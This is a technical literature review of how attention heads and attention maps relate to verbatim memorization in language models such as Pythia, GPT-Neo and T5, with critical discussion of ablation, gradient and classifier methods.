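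GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token. When Ran-Milo and colleagues gave the first token the second position's vector, the average attention weight on the first token fell to 0.02. When they instead erased the first token's identity and kept its position, the weight stayed at 0.56. The sink therefore depended on position and hardly at all on the word. They note that models lacking parts of GPT-2's mechanism still have sinks, so the sink in Pythia may differ in cause and strength.

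The following invented rows show how a sink affects entropy. The last column is calculated after removing the first token and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1.

| Row | Weight on first token | Remaining weight | Entropy | Entropy without first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 on each of ten tokens | 0.56 | 2.30 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 on one token | 0.33 | 0 |
| C | 0.96 | 0.004 on each of ten tokens | 0.26 | 2.30 |

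Apart from the sink, row A spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens and row B concentrates on one, which is the difference a study of retrieval would want to detect. Yet their entropies, 0.56 and 0.33, are both low. If $s$ is the weight on the first token and $H_{rest}$ is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling, the entropy of the full row is

$$H = -s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s) + (1-s)\,H_{rest}$$

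With $s = 0.9$, only a tenth of any difference in $H_{rest}$ remains, so 2.30 shrinks to 0.23.

A sink can also produce the opposite error, as row C shows. Row C has the lowest entropy of the three and is the only one that counts as saturated, but its attention to the rest of the text is as diffuse as row A's. A slightly stronger sink is enough to lower entropy and raise saturation. Agreement between heads would also be high if many had rows like C, because their largest weights would all be on the first token.

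In *FlashMem*, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026) say this makes entropy computed from raw attention weights unreliable. Their system uses attention entropy to decide when a language model should consolidate its memory of a long task. Before computing the entropy, the system sets the weights on sink tokens to zero and rescales the rest, as in the last column of the table.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro do not mention attention sinks or say that they excluded the first token, and their entropy formula includes it. Some of the saturation and agreement they report may therefore come from a shared sink. To explain why memorized text scores higher, the sink would have to be stronger on memorized text. This is conceivable if heads use less of the context when the next token is easy to predict, but the published averages can't show whether it happened. Recomputing the three measures without the first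 token would show how much of the difference remains.

Removing the first token would still leave other positions that many heads attend to at once, such as the line breaks that Dentan and colleagues pointed out. Line breaks are common in the code that Pythia memorizes. In repeated text, a head that puts nearly all its attention on the earlier occurrence may be retrieving a token exactly, as the associative-memory theory describes, but only by copying it from the prompt.

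### Denser attention in fine-tuned models

An earlier study seems to point in the opposite direction. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) associated memorization with attention spread over many tokens. They fine-tuned T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model, separately on several tasks. They then prompted each model with the beginnings of its training inputs and used a plagiarism detector to check whether the output resembled the rest of any training input. The detector counted paraphrases and condensed versions as well as exact copies, so this is a looser test than extraction.

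| Task | Memorization before fine-tuning | Memorization after fine-tuning | Attention after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing news | 13.98% | 22.33% | Spread over the input |
| Medical dialogue | 1.60% | 8.27% | Spread over the input |
| Classifying film reviews | 0.78% | 0.80% | Concentrated on a few tokens |
| Answering questions from a passage | 0.08% | 0.15% | Concentrated on a few tokens |

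Zeng and colleagues explain the pattern by how much of the input a task requires. A model can classify a review from a few telling words, but it has to draw on a whole article to summarize it. They argue that a model trained on tasks like summarization has to encode more of its input and therefore memorizes more. They also fine-tuned one T5-base model to summarize a set of clothing reviews and another to classify the same reviews, and the summarization model memorized more.

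However, the study compares different tasks, not memorized and non-memorized sequences within one task. A summarization model would need to spread its attention over an article whether or not it had memorized it. Zeng and colleagues also found similar attention patterns in T5-base before fine-tuning, so memorizing the fine-tuning data cannot have created them. They regard the pattern as a basic characteristic of the task and suggest using it to predict, before fine-tuning, how much a model will memorize.

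They also measured attention differently. T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, and their maps show attention from output tokens to input tokens. They averaged these maps over all heads in the last layer and judged them by eye. Averaging can make concentrated attention look diffuse. If ten heads each put all their weight on a different token, every head has an entropy of 0, but the averaged map gives each token a weight of 0.1 and has an entropy of 2.30. Dense maps for summarization can therefore come from focused individual heads, so they don't contradict the lower entropy per head that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured on memorized text.

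## Individual attention heads linked to memorization

Averages over all heads can hide a single head that matters much more than the rest. Stoehr and colleagues looked for such a head in GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and identified head 2 in layer 1 (both numbered from 0). They called it a "memorization head" because it stood out in several of their analyses, and they found that it attends mainly to rare words. If the name is accurate, the head should do something for memorized passages that it doesn't do for other text.

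### Finding the head with gradients

A gradient measures how much the model's error would change if one of its weights changed slightly. Stoehr and colleagues calculated the error on the last 50 tokens of a passage as the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. They divided each layer into 50 components: the query, key, value and output matrices of each of the 12 heads, plus two feed-forward matrices. A component's score was the largest absolute gradient among its weights, so one extreme weight could determine it. They averaged the scores separately over 50 memorized and 50 non-memorized passages.

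Gradients were smaller overall on the memorized passages, as they would be on any text the model predicts well. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the gradient of $-\log p$ with respect to that token's logit is $p - 1$, which is -0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and -0.8 when $p$ is 0.2. The gradients with respect to the model's weights are computed from these logit gradients, so they tend to shrink too.

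More surprisingly, the lower layers had a larger share of the gradient on memorized passages. Suppose the lower and upper halves of a model have gradients of 3 and 1 on a memorized passage, and 4 and 8 on another passage. The lower half then has 75 percent of the total on the memorized passage and 33 percent on the other, although its gradient is smaller in absolute terms. Dentan and colleagues lose this distinction between share and absolute size when they summarize the result as memorized samples having larger gradients in the lower layers. Stoehr and colleagues' abstract gives the same impression, but the caption of their main gradient figure describes the lower-layer gradients of memorized text as smaller in absolute terms.

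The layer pattern shifted smoothly from non-memorized through partly memorized to fully memorized passages, as it would if recall draws on ordinary pattern learning.

Head 2 in layer 1 stood out because of its value matrix, which determines what information the head passes on. The same matrix was prominent under a second objective, which raised the error on a memorized passage while keeping predictions on non-memorized passages unchanged. Stoehr and colleagues then used this objective to make the model forget memorized passages, updating only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients. This worked at least as well as updating every weight, but updating a random 0.1 percent did not work.

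The gradients therefore identified weights that matter for memorized text. But the 0.1 percent came from the whole model, and Stoehr and colleagues never switched off head 2 or fine-tuned it alone. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* overstates the result in describing it as ablating memorization by fine-tuning a single head.

### Rare words as a signature

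Stoehr and colleagues examined the head's attention from the first generated token back to the 50-token prefix. In one memorized passage, a sign-up notice for a newsletter about Washington politics, head 2 attended to words such as "Washington", "Subscribe", "email" and "offers", while most other heads in the layer attended more to punctuation and common function words.

They hypothesize that the model computes a signature of the passage, a "bag of its rare words", and uses it to look up what it stored in training. The head would add up the value vectors of "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email" at the position where the continuation begins. The signature is called a "bag" because a sum largely ignores word order. Later layers could match this sum to a stored pattern and raise the probability of the memorized continuation. Rare words would make a good signature because few passages share the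 same combination of them, whereas nearly every English passage contains "of".

A perturbation test gives the idea some support. Stoehr and colleagues replaced each prefix token in turn with a random token and let the model continue. In one passage, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix, cut the exact match from 50 tokens to 5. Huang and colleagues likewise found that in sequences without a clear structure, memorized tokens depend on relatively rare tokens in the prefix.

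The drop of 45 may exaggerate the damage, because the model can return to the memorized text after its first mistake, as it did with the notice from *The Nation*. "Email" was also an extreme case. On average, replacing a token disturbed the continuation less in memorized passages than in others. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) found that altering a small set of the same model's internal connections easily disrupted recall. They attribute the disagreement to the difference in method.

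The test also changes two things at once, since each replacement removes one token and adds another. Most tokens in a model's vocabulary are rare, so replacing even a comma with a random token usually adds a misleading rare word to the signature. Researchers could test the hypothesis more directly by replacing rare words with common ones and checking whether this does more harm than replacing one common word with another.

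### What the correlation shows

The strongest quantitative evidence for the rare-word account is a correlation of -0.97 between the head's attention and token frequency. To calculate it, Stoehr and colleagues ranked each passage's prefix tokens from rarest to most frequent, by their counts in the whole collection, and added up the attention each rank received. Head 2 had the strongest correlation in its layer.

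The correlation covers every passage, and only about 3 percent of the passages counted as memorized. It therefore describes what the head does in general, and would hardly change if the head behaved differently on memorized text. Calculating it separately for memorized and non-memorized passages would have been a simple way to check for such a difference.

The figure also gives little information about individual tokens. Adding up attention over thousands of passages cancels most of the variation between them, so the totals can follow frequency closely even if frequency predicts attention poorly in any one passage. In addition, because repeated tokens share a rank, many prefixes have no tokens in the highest ranks, which are for the most frequent tokens. These empty ranks receive no attention, which can add to a negative correlation for any head, but this doesn't explain why head 2 stood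 out from the others.

Rare-word heads also appear in translation models. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French. In every model, one first-layer head attended to the least frequent tokens in a sentence and mattered far more to the output than the other heads in that layer. In the model trained on subtitles, this head gave its largest weight to the rarest token in 66 percent of sentences, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common tokens. They measured the importance of heads on a development set separate from the training data, so recall of training sentences is unlikely to explain this head's importance.

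Unlike GPT-Neo, these translation models process the whole sentence at once, so the two heads are not exact counterparts. Still, attention to rare words seems useful for language processing in general, probably because rare words reveal more about a text's subject than common ones.

Stoehr and colleagues' activation patching does not confirm the head's role either. For 50 memorized passages, they patched values at the replaced token's position between runs with and without the replacement, and measured the effect on the first continuation token that had changed. They acknowledge in their related work section that patching points to other components, but write elsewhere that their methods agree. Patching head outputs only at the replaced token could miss a head that attends to this token from a later position. Head 2 may therefore still be involved, but there is no direct evidence that it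 causes recall.

### Removing one head from Pythia

In *Don't Forget!*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues set the parameters of individual heads to zero, one at a time, in three attention layers that they had chosen through their analysis of training. They used 64 memorized sequences from Pythia's training data, excluding code and text that repeats itself. Half of the sequences occur more than five times in that data, which they call recited, and the rest occur at most five times, which they call recollected.

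Most heads had little effect, but without head 0 in layer 0 the model reproduced only 5 recited sequences and 1 recollected sequence. The researchers had sampled 32 sequences of each kind, though their wording could suggest 64 of each. The intact model probably reproduced somewhat fewer than the full 64, because between 10 and 20 percent of the study's memorized sequences had already failed the extraction test in the intact models. The researchers attributed these failures to small numerical differences in hardware and software. The passage doesn't name the model, but it is probably Pythia-1B, the main model of the study.

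This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the head is necessary for reproducing these sequences. It doesn't show that the head is necessary only for memorized text, since average error on the control sequences, which the model had not memorized, rose by about 0.25. Error is $-\log p$, so the typical probability of a correct token in these controls fell by about 22 percent.

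An exact match over 32 tokens is also far more sensitive to small disturbances than an average error is. Suppose removing the head made the model choose a wrong token 7 percent of the time, independently at each step. The chance of reproducing a whole suffix would be $0.93^{32}$, or about 10 percent, which is close to what Eichin and colleagues observed. A modest general disturbance could therefore eliminate nearly all exact recall. For a fair comparison, the researchers could count how many of the model's own 32-token continuations of ordinary text stay identical without the head.

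The head's position is another reason to suspect a general disturbance. Because Pythia's heads and feed-forward layers work in parallel, the layer 0 heads are the model's earliest source of context. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) likens the first layer to an extension of the embedding, the initial encoding of each token. Removing this layer deprives the rest of the network of the immediate context, and removing a single head does the same to a lesser degree. In the small artificial model of *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), every layer 0 head became critical to the task once the model had learned it, because these heads read the input.

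Setting a head to zero can damage a model's performance even if the head's output doesn't depend on the text. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that always adds the same value to the residual stream. Later layers learn to rely on this value, and the model may fail without it. Replacing the head's output with its average over many texts would avoid this problem by keeping the constant part.

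Eichin and colleagues also found a more selective intervention in Pythia-1B. They set about 2 in every 100,000 parameters to zero, chosen for their influence on the memorized sequences. The model then reproduced none of those sequences, and its error on control text rose by less than 0.1. Most of these parameters were in attention layers. Recall can therefore be partly separated from general processing, but apparently not by removing one whole head. In models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, the same search found no single head with a comparable effect.

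### Important heads in six model families

Chen and colleagues searched more widely, ablating every head one at a time in models from six families. They replaced each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer, rather than setting it to zero. They then had the model generate the memorized suffix again and compared the result with the original. They used 10,000 memorized sequences per domain for models of up to 7 billion parameters and 2,500 for larger ones.

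Their formula for a head's importance is

$$IM = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} I(p_k = t_k)$$

with the indices simplified here. $I$ equals 1 if the tokens generated with and without the head match at position $k$, and 0 otherwise. As printed, the formula gives the maximum score of 1 to a head whose removal changes nothing, yet Chen and colleagues state that a higher score means a more important head. Their appendix resolves the contradiction. It explains a score of 0.15 for layer 0 of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo1 model as 15 percent of tokens changing, so the equals sign should almost certainly be an inequality sign.

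For each domain, the researchers listed the 20 percent of heads with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of heads on both by the number on at least one. Two random lists would share 4 percent of all heads and together cover 36 percent, which gives an overlap of about 11 percent. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Mean overlap between domains | Mean overlap between sequences in one domain | Heads on the list in every domain |
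|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 46.2% | 58.0% | 1.56% |
| Pythia 12B | 15.0% | 67.6% | 0% |
| OLMo2 1B | 52.1% | 57.7% | 4.69% |
| OLMo2 32B | 20.8% | 91.2% | 3.12% |
| OLMo3 32B | 22.5% | 96.6% | 1.37% |
| OpenLLaMA 13B | 17.7% | 83.9% | 0.44% |
| StarCoder 7B | 13.6% | 96.8% | 0% |

In the larger models, different domains share only slightly more important heads than expected by chance. For Pythia 12B, an overlap of 15 percent means that two domains share about 26 percent of their important heads, compared with 20 percent for random lists. Sequences from the same domain agree much more on which heads are important. Some of this agreement could be an artifact of tied scores. A score based on 32 tokens can take only 33 values, so many heads in large models probably tie near zero, and the rule for breaking ties can put the same heads on every list.

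Chen and colleagues conclude from the last column that a few heads are crucial for memorization itself. The number of heads on every domain's list is well above chance in most models, because a random head would almost never appear on all of them. However, they ablated heads only while the model was generating memorized sequences. A head that the model needs for all text would also appear on every list, so these heads may not be specific to memorization. In Pythia 12B and StarCoder 7B, no head was on every list, which counts against a universal memorization head in those models.

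The layers that contain important heads also vary. In both Pythia 12B and OLMo2 13B, the heads shared across domains were most common in the early to middle layers. Their number then fell steadily in Pythia, while OLMo2 had more of them in the middle to later layers. When Chen and colleagues averaged importance by layer, models within a family had similar profiles, and so did the three OLMo generations. Profiles differed more between other families, and StarCoder's differed most from the rest.

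They infer that a model's training recipe determines its memorization structure. The profiles might equally reflect how each family processes text in general, and running the same ablations on non-memorized text would distinguish the two explanations. Either way, a result about head 2 in layer 1 of GPT-Neo gives little indication of which heads are linked to memorization in another family.

The effect of a single head also shrinks as models grow. Removing a layer 0 head changed about 15 percent of the output tokens in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo1 model but only about 5 percent in the 7-billion-parameter version. Similarly, Eichin and colleagues did not find one decisive head in larger Pythia models.

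### Specific to memorization or generally needed

Research on other abilities shows how easily a generally important head can look specialized. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed one early head from a small language model, and its accuracy on school math problems fell from 60.4 to 2.6 percent. Removing a randomly chosen early head also lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points, which suggests that the first drop may not reflect a role specific to mathematics. Mishra treats this test as an uncontrolled probe and draws no conclusion from it. In the main experiments, Mishra could not separate components specific to reasoning from generally important ones.

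*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which examines how a model reassembles a word split into unusual pieces, includes the kind of control that the memorization studies lack. For split words, copying the output of layer 1 attention from one run into another closed 50.8 percent of the gap between the two runs' later internal representations. The control applied the same intervention to pairs of ordinary words and closed 6.2 percent of the gap. This attention layer therefore takes part in general processing but contributes about eight times as much to reassembling words.

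No comparable figure exists for the heads linked to memorization. On present evidence, the rare-word head in GPT-Neo and head 0 in Pythia are more likely to be general-purpose heads that memorized text also depends on. That dependence is unproven for the GPT-Neo head because none of these studies removed it. A head could still contribute disproportionately to recall without being used only for recall, as layer 1 attention does for split words. Researchers could test this by removing a head and comparing how often continuations change for memorized text and for matched new text.

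## Classifying memorized text from attention maps

Studying one head at a time can miss a pattern that spreads over many heads, and an average such as attention entropy ignores which positions receive the weight. Dentan and colleagues instead trained small neural networks, of a kind common in image recognition, to sort whole attention maps into classes of memorized and non-memorized text. If the networks learned a set of classes easily, the researchers took this as a sign that the classes correspond to different attention mechanisms.

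### Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect

They began with the three classes that Prashanth, Deng and colleagues used in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* to sort the sequences that Pythia models had memorized. The names refer to human memory, since people recite what they have heard many times, reconstruct a passage from its general pattern, and occasionally recollect something they met only once.

| Class | Rule | Example | Copies |
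|---|---|---|---|
| Recite | At least six copies in the training data | Part of a court opinion on summary judgment | 86 |
| Reconstruct | Fewer than six copies, and the text repeats itself or counts in equal steps | The numbers from 181 to 202 | 2 |
| Recollect | All other memorized sequences | A Bible passage about entering "through the narrow door" | 4 |

A copy is an exact occurrence of the 32-token suffix. The number of copies takes priority, so a highly repetitive text can still belong to Recite. For example, a biblical list of tribes, each followed by the number 12,000, belongs to Recite because it has seven copies.

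Recollect also contains some doubtful cases. The template rule is so strict that code defining "mode_custom_5" and then "mode_custom_6" in the same wording didn't meet it and was put in Recollect. Much of the prose in Recollect is legal or religious. Such texts often exist in many slightly different versions, which a count of exact copies misses. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the model memorizes the small differences in translation or numbering between versions.

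Prashanth and colleagues set the boundary at six copies because Pythia's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts a text) differed most between memorized and non-memorized sequences at that number. Additional copies made memorization more likely below the boundary but hardly mattered above it. They also trained simple statistical models to predict which sequences Pythia would memorize. Using a separate model for each of the three classes worked better overall than using one model for all sequences, although the Recollect model wrongly predicted memorization for many sequences.

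For the 12-billion-parameter model, the published counts work out to 84 percent Recite, 3 percent Reconstruct and 13 percent Recollect. The percentages printed beside the counts are slightly different, and the error affects one of the paper's conclusions. Calculated from the counts, Reconstruct's share was 3.0 percent when training was 86 percent complete and 2.9 percent at the end, but Prashanth and colleagues report a sudden increase near the end of training and suggest that the model had a breakthrough in learning complex templates.

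### Training networks on attention maps

Dentan and colleagues tested whether these classes, or any others, match the attention weights. For each set of classes, they followed the same procedure:

1. They ran 64-token sequences from the Pile through Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and recorded the attention maps.
2. They merged the maps of all heads in a layer into one, keeping either the largest or the average weight in each cell. This reduced the 1,440 maps of the largest model to 36.
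3. They trained a convolutional network on the merged maps of 4,000 sequences from each class.
4. They tested the network on another 2,000 sequences from each class.

A convolutional network slides small grids of learned numbers, here 6 by 6 or 8 by 8 cells, across its input and detects a pattern wherever it occurs. This suits attention maps because when a phrase moves to another place in the text, its attention pattern moves too and keeps roughly the same shape. Dentan and colleagues used small networks, with at most about 326,000 parameters, and trained them for only three passes over the data. They wanted classes that stand out in the maps, and a more powerful network could eventually learn to separate classes that don't.

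The study used eight network designs for each of the three Pythia models and tested each network after every pass. This gave 144,000 predictions per class, though many were for the same sequences.

To score a class, they combined two proportions. Precision, *P*, is the share of maps assigned to the class that really belong there. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of the class's maps that the network finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

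$$F_1 = \frac{2PH}{P+H}$$

For Recollect, precision was 62.7 percent and the hit rate was 66.7 percent, giving an F1 of 64.7 percent. Dentan and colleagues ranked each set of classes by its lowest F1, so that one poorly recognized class would lower a set's rank even if the network recognized the others well.

The researchers compared 54 sets of classes, half with three classes and half with four. Every set had a class for non-memorized text. They divided the memorized sequences by number of copies (with a boundary at 5, 50 or 1,000), by features of the text, or by both. The features were whether the text fit Prashanth and colleagues' template rule, whether it fit a broader rule that defines a class called Guess, and whether it was code.

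### Two classes of memorized text

The highest-ranking set has only two classes of memorized text, Guess and everything else, which Dentan and colleagues call Recall. The table shows this set and some of the others.

| Classes in addition to non-memorized text | Lowest F1 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess, Recall | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| Text that fits a template, the rest | 87.7% | 90.7% |
| More than five copies, the rest | 80.8% | 85.1% |
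| Code, the rest | 75.6% | 81.3% |
| At most 50 copies, code, the rest | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect | 64.7% | 79.6% |

Four classes are harder to tell apart than three, so Dentan and colleagues also rescaled the scores so that random guessing gets 0 percent and perfect classification gets 100. On this scale, the best three-class set scored 83.6 percent and the best four-class set scored 63.7 percent. Recite, Reconstruct and Recollect score about 53 percent by the same formula. The set with Guess and Recall also ranked highest for each of the three Pythia models.

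The ranking depends on the choice of the lowest F1. By mean F1, Prashanth and colleagues' classes do better than the four-class set that officially beats them, and their template rule without any count of copies does better than Guess and Recall. Their classes rank low mainly because of Recollect, as the networks' assignments show:

| True class | Assigned to non-memorized | Assigned to Recite | Assigned to Reconstruct | Assigned to Recollect |
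|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-memorized | 84.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 12.9% |
| Recite | 1.9% | 76.9% | 4.3% | 16.9% |
| Reconstruct | 0.1% | 0.2% | 90.0% | 9.7% |
| Recollect | 6.2% | 9.5% | 17.6% | 66.7% |

The networks most often mistook Recollect for Reconstruct, as one would expect if Recollect contains templated code that the strict rule missed. Dentan and colleagues give an example with five copies, a list of software libraries in which each line repeats a long file path and changes only one part. Its attention maps have the same diagonal stripes as those of a Reconstruct sequence.

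### The overlap rule behind Guess

The Guess class was meant to include such cases. A memorized sequence belongs to Guess if it fits the template rule or if either of two ROUGE scores, which measure how much two texts overlap, is at least 0.5. Dentan and colleagues do not state which texts they compared, but presumably they compared the prefix with the suffix, because they say the threshold means that the prefix constrains half of the suffix.

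ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this series has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Suppose the prefix is "red apples cost two dollars" and the suffix is "green apples cost three dollars". The longest series of words they share in order is "apples cost dollars", so ROUGE-L is 6/10, or 0.6, and the sequence belongs to Guess. ROUGE-3 counts shared runs of three consecutive words, and these texts have none, so the score is 0.

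The example also shows that overlap is an imperfect measure of how predictable a suffix is. Nothing in the prefix indicates that the next apples will be green or cost three dollars, so a model that produces this suffix exactly may well be recalling it. Conversely, a sequence that counts in Roman numerals is easy to continue, but it would probably be classified as Recall because the template rule detects digits and the overlap could be low.

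Guess and Recall are therefore labels for two kinds of text. To show that the model guessed a sequence, researchers would need to compare it with a model trained without that sequence, and Dentan and colleagues did not do this. Their abstract also attributes the Recall class to high duplication in the training data, although the definition of that class doesn't use the number of copies.

Raising the ROUGE thresholds above 0.5 made little difference. The lowest F1 was 74.4 percent with both thresholds at 0.1. It rose to 83.7 percent at 0.3 and 88.8 percent at 0.5 (in a separate run from the main result), then stayed between 87.9 and 89.2 percent up to 0.9. At 0.9 the suffix must be almost a copy of the prefix, so few sequences qualify beyond those that already fit a template. The networks thus recognized strong repetition about as well as moderate repetition, and did worse only with weak overlap.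 These results give no reason to think that 0.5 marks a boundary between two mechanisms.

### Which layers the networks relied on

Dentan and colleagues then examined which parts of the attention maps led the networks to their decisions. Standard methods for explaining image classifiers worked poorly, because a color photograph has three channels (red, green and blue) while these inputs have up to 36, one for each layer. They developed their own method:

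1. For each attention weight, they estimated how much a small increase would raise the network's score for the correct class, ignoring negative contributions at each step of the calculation.
2. They subtracted the average of the same estimates for the other classes. This removes features that favor every class equally.
3. They set negative results to zero and rescaled the rest.
4. They multiplied each result by the attention weight itself, so that only positions that actually received attention would count. They then kept the largest value over the heads in each layer and averaged over all sequences in the class.

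The results for Pythia 12B, with layers numbered from 1 to 36, differ clearly between the classes:

| Class | Most important layers | Pattern in the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | Low layers, with a peak at layer 6 | Diagonal stripes over the prefix positions |
| Non-memorized | Middle layers | None described |
| Recall | Layers 31 to 36, with a peak at layer 36 | Weight just below the main diagonal |

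A diagonal stripe appears when successive tokens each attend to a token the same distance back. In Guess sequences, the stripes connect the suffix with similar wording in the prefix. Weight just below the main diagonal means that a position attends to the few tokens just before it.

Dentan and colleagues interpret the Recall pattern using earlier work by Huang and colleagues, in which certain tokens in the prefix trigger only some of the memorized tokens and the model fills in the rest from its general knowledge of language. On this interpretation, the model fills in those tokens through short-range attention in the last layers. This could also explain why other researchers were able to reduce memorization by bypassing the last attention layers without much damage to the model's general performance.

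Dentan and colleagues use the Guess pattern to explain the results of Stoehr and colleagues, who had linked memorization to the lower layers and to a low-layer head that attends to rare words. They found that 54 percent of the samples in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset were code. Since code has a strict syntax, they suggest that the lower layers matter for regular text like that in Guess, and that the earlier result probably doesn't apply to all memorization.

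The figure is a reason for caution about the dataset, but the explanation remains untested. Nearly half of the samples were not code, and Dentan and colleagues did not repeat the earlier analysis on prose and code separately. A head that attends to rare words also behaves differently from one that follows a repeated phrase, even if both are in the lower layers.

The subtraction in the second step also limits the method. A layer that is essential for recalling every memorized sequence would still score low if it behaved similarly on ordinary text, because it would hardly help the networks distinguish the classes. Dentan and colleagues conclude from the scores that the middle layers contribute little to memorizing Recall sequences, but the scores show only where the maps differ. They acknowledge that their localization is indirect and suggest combining it with ablations for each class.

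### Whether the text alone would be enough

The Guess and Recall labels depend only on the text and on the model having memorized it. A short program could therefore separate the two classes perfectly by applying the template and ROUGE rules, without running a language model. High accuracy on this distinction shows only that overlap between prefix and suffix is visible in attention maps, and is not evidence that the model uses two mechanisms. Any repetitive text, memorized or not, already shows this overlap as stripes in its attention maps.

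The number of copies of a sequence depends on the rest of the training data, so it can't be determined from the sequence alone. The benchmark therefore compared some labels that are fully determined by the text with others that are not. This gave the text-based labels an advantage, whatever mechanisms the model uses.

Distinguishing memorized from non-memorized sequences is a more informative test, because no rule about the text determines the answer. Still, a network could tell the two groups apart by their differences in content. Dentan and colleagues report no classifier trained on the text alone, in the paper or its supplement, so it is unknown how close one would come to 89.0 percent.

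*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It uses six features of a sequence to predict whether a model will memorize it during fine-tuning. One feature depends only on the text and measures how far a standard compression program can shrink it. Memorized sequences were more compressible on average, so this feature partly separated them from the rest, but it was the weakest of the six. Features based on the model's error and gradients were much stronger, and gradients alone scored above 0.99 on two datasets.

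Compressibility is a crude summary of a text, and a classifier with access to the words would probably do better. The stronger features raise a different problem for the attention study, because the researchers calculated them before the model could have memorized the sequences through fine-tuning. A model's internal response to a text can therefore indicate that the text is easy to memorize, even if the model hasn't memorized it. Attention maps might contain similar information, in which case a network could recognize memorized sequences without detecting recall.

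Two controls would help to separate these possibilities. The first is to train the same networks on a 64-by-64 table with a 1 wherever two tokens in the text are identical and a 0 elsewhere. This table records all exact repetition in the text but contains no information about the language model. The second is to use attention maps from a model that never trained on the sequences, such as one of Huang and colleagues' paired models. If the networks could still identify the "memorized" sequences from those maps, they would be recognizing a type of text.

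The networks assigned 6.0 percent of non-memorized sequences to Guess. If most of these were repetitive, that would suggest the networks use repetition as a sign of memorization, but Dentan and colleagues don't describe these sequences. A class of repetitive text that the model had not memorized would have tested this directly.

### Rare and duplicated sequences

The networks' trouble with Recollect led Dentan and colleagues to conclude that few-shot memorization (memorizing a sequence after only a few copies) has no distinct attention mechanism and may be an illusion. They cite Huang and colleagues' finding that most such sequences either have approximate copies in the training data or follow a template.

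The argument about templates is persuasive, given the code that ended up in Recollect. The networks' errors are weaker evidence, because small networks with little training can fail to detect a real difference. Merging the heads of each layer would also hide a difference in which head is active. The networks separated rare from duplicated sequences better than the low F1 suggests. When they assigned a Recollect sequence to either Recollect or Recite, they were correct 88 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for Recite sequences. These results may reflect differences in content, since licenses and web page boilerplate tend to have many copies, but they don't support the claim that duplication makes no meaningful difference to the attention weights.

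*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* studies the same distinction by examining how Pythia learns and forgets the two kinds of sequence. Eichin and colleagues compared 32 recited and 32 recollected sequences with 64 that the model had not memorized, half rare and half duplicated.

Their method divides each training update into parts, such as the part due to one training sequence, and calculates how each part changes the model's error on a given sequence:

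$$\text{change in error} = -\,\|\Phi\|\;\|u\|\;\cos(\Phi, u)$$

Here $\|\Phi\|$ measures how sensitive the error is to changes in the model's parameters, and $\|u\|$ is the size of that part of the update. The cosine, which Eichin and colleagues call alignment, lies between -1 and 1. If it is positive, the update reduces the error and the model learns the sequence, but if it is negative, the error increases and the model starts to forget the sequence.

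They measured how strongly each sequence aligned with the update from its own copy. In Pythia-1B, this alignment averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for non-memorized ones. A single copy thus moved the model more directly towards reproducing a memorized sequence, especially a recited one.

The two kinds of memorized sequence differed more in their alignment with the rest of the training data. For recited sequences, this alignment became negative by step 256 and kept falling until the end of training, so other text pushed the model towards forgetting them. For recollected sequences, it stayed close to zero. Weight decay, which slightly shrinks all parameters during training, showed a similar difference. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited sequences need many copies because the model has to keep relearning them, while recollected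 sequences stay memorized with few copies because other training barely affects them.

These measurements come from simulated updates. Eichin and colleagues inserted each sequence into a batch at saved points in training and calculated the effect it would have had, rather than locating the real copies in the training data. With only 32 sequences of each kind, the averages may also depend on the particular texts.

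The alignment measures helped predict memorization. At step 10,000, about 7 percent of the way through training, a simple classifier that used only the model's error identified memorized sequences with 84.4 percent accuracy, and adding the alignment measures raised this to 90.6 percent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, they raised it from 77.3 to 88.3 percent.

This doesn't conflict with Dentan and colleagues' result about attention. A model could learn two sequences under very different conditions and still use the same mechanism to reproduce them. Eichin and colleagues themselves found some evidence of a shared mechanism, since removing the first head in Pythia's first layer kept the model from reproducing almost any sequence of either kind. Both kinds also aligned most strongly with their own copies in the feed-forward layers, which attention maps don't show.

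Even the difference in forgetting does not necessarily mean that the model learns in two ways. Suppose training on other text erodes some sequences quickly and others slowly. A sequence with many copies in the training data can be memorized in either case, but one with few copies will remain only if it erodes slowly. The recollected sequences in the finished model would then be hard to forget because the model had already forgotten the rare sequences that erode quickly.

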